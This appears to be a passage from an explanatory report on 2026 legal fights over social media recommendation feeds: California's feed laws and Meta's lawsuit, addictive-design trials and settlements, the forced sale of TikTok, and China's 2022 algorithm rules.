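On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law, answering the question that *Moody* had left open. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that a platform that bans posts about self-harm makes a moral judgement, which can be expressive, whereas one that recommends cat videos does so because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors have a message about cats. Davila called the personalised feed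 "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

The audits of X suggest that its feed doesn't accurately reflect users' values or their tastes in political posts. But that doesn't necessarily make the feed a message from X. If X shows a user infuriating posts because its algorithm counts angry replies as a sign of interest, X has made a bad prediction rather than expressed an opinion. The companies' better argument is that a single score combines these predictions with rules against harmful content, so a court can't easily separate the expressive part.

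*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell, points out that Davila's reasoning could help platforms elsewhere, because if a feed merely passes on other people's speech, Section 230 should cover it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes SB 976 for a different reason. Mackey's *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) argues that teenagers have their own right to receive what other users post. This argument does not depend on whether the ranking is speech, because the posts themselves are speech. California can reply that teenagers can still find every post by searching for it, though few people search for posts they don't know about. The companies appealed, and Davila refused to suspend enforcement in the meantime. In October the state told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming,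 addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

California has since passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027. Companies could be fined up to $50,000 for each affected child. Rijo (2026), in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, reports that Meta sued on 4 November. In its complaint, Meta argues both that arranging posts is its own speech and that Section 230 stops states from punishing it for how it displays other people's speech. *Anderson* treats these two arguments as incompatible. Meta did not challenge a rule that could affect far more people, which bars platforms without an age verification system from offering these features to users of any age.

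### Trials over addictive design

Thousands of families, schools and states have sued social media companies, alleging that their products are addictive. To avoid Section 230, lawyers generally target features the companies built, such as endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations, rather than particular posts. The main results so far come mostly from Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*:

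| Plaintiff | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, in Los Angeles | In March a jury found Meta and Google liable. They must pay $6 million in damages, and Meta is appealing. |
| New Mexico | In March a jury decided on $375 million in penalties against Meta. In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention. |
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, a week after a trial began. |
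| Alabama | In September TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million. |
| Two teenagers, in Los Angeles | TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled by 2 November, on confidential terms. |

The Los Angeles cases were *bellwethers*, trials that courts hold first to show both sides how juries might value thousands of similar claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that settling them defeats this purpose. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win. In his view, it is hard for a plaintiff to prove that a specific feature caused her harm, but juries may not care about that.

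A verdict about a whole app also can't show how much of the harm came from ranking. The jury in K.G.M.'s case was not asked to compare her with a similar girl who had used a chronological feed, and no such comparison exists.

The largest settlement changes how long teenagers can use Meta's apps more than what the apps show them. Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The daily limit falls to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms. Meta must offer teenagers a non-personalised feed but does not have to make it the default, and few people switch away from a default feed. An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees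 to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Spread over ten years, the annual payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The New Mexico judge also did not order changes to the ranking algorithms, because of concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He did limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. Crowell writes that the same court found that Section 230 does not protect algorithms and engagement features. Both accounts could be right, since making a company pay for past harm interferes less with its editorial choices than telling it how to rank posts in the future.

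### The forced sale of TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The law's supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on about 170 million American users, and that it could secretly make ByteDance promote some subjects and suppress others. Since every user gets a different feed, hardly anyone would notice if videos about Taiwan became slightly less common.

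The US government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. Supporters of the law could reply that such manipulation is hard to detect and that China might save it for a crisis. But the same argument would justify restricting any foreign-owned media company, even one that had done nothing wrong.

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, relying only on the threat to users' data. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, which meant that the law had to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and could not burden much more speech than necessary. The court found that the law met this test as a way to protect data, and that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone. It therefore did not decide whether fear of a manipulated feed could justify a forced sale,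 although a lower court had accepted that reason too. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the court avoided the issue, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". After *Moody*, an American-owned platform seems unlikely to lose First Amendment protection for the kind of steering that Congress feared from ByteDance.

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data, content moderation and recommendation algorithm. The software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data, and Oracle is responsible for securing the algorithm. TikTok's global business kept advertising and online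 shopping.

The 2024 law forbids the American business from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm, so some members of Congress questioned the licence. Retraining should remove most of the biases the old model learned, but not those written into the code or the choice of what to reward, which the joint venture has to find and change itself.

The sale also gave new owners with their own interests the power to steer the feed. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is an ally of Trump. Days after the transfer, users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of the administration, and California's governor announced a review. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. As with X, outsiders would need internal records to check this explanation, and the 2024 law does not require the new owners to publish any.

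### China's 2022 provisions

China's detailed rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, issued them jointly with three other government bodies. The rules cover social feeds, search engines, shopping sites and the software that assigns work to delivery drivers.

| Article | What companies must do |
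|---|---|
| 8 | Not use models that induce addiction or excessive spending |
| 11 | Actively display content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of trending searches |
| 14 | Not manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion |
| 17 | Let users turn off personalised recommendations, and choose or delete the labels that describe their interests |
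| 18 | Not use algorithms to induce internet addiction in minors |
| 24 | Register any algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |

Article 17 gives users more control than most American users have. It lets them turn off personalized recommendations or delete individual labels that an app has assigned to them. For example, if a shopping app labelled a man a parent because he once looked up baby clothes for a present, he can delete that label and keep his other recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer an off switch, but not editable labels. Major Chinese apps, including Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, added off switches when the Chinese rules took effect.

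The registry gives the government much more information about a feed than it gives users. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022, with a short general description of each algorithm. Companies also submit assessments of their own algorithms, but the public cannot see them. Fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can also suspend services, which gives Chinese companies another reason to obey.

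Articles 11 and 14 of the same law protect users from manipulation by companies while requiring companies to serve the state's own influence. A company may not secretly push a topic up the trending list to sway the public, but it must put approved material there. Chinese users cannot vote out the authorities, and censorship makes it dangerous to campaign against their choices. These facts weaken an argument a Chinese official could make, that every ranking favours something and that elected or appointed authorities have a better claim to choose than a firm selling advertisements.

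Rules that protect users can also help the state. A ban on addictive feeds benefits teenagers who can't stop scrolling, but it also gives officials a reason to inspect how the feeds work. The US Constitution would almost certainly forbid a rule like China's Article 11, because *Moody* prevents states from imposing their preferred mix of views on a private feed. The same protection makes it harder for California to enforce its limits on children's feeds.

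Turning off personalisation does not remove officially promoted content. A Douyin user who does so stops the company from choosing videos based on her past viewing, but Article 11 still applies to the home page and trending list that she sees instead. The home page and trending list may also make up more of what she sees, because the app no longer selects other videos to match her interests.
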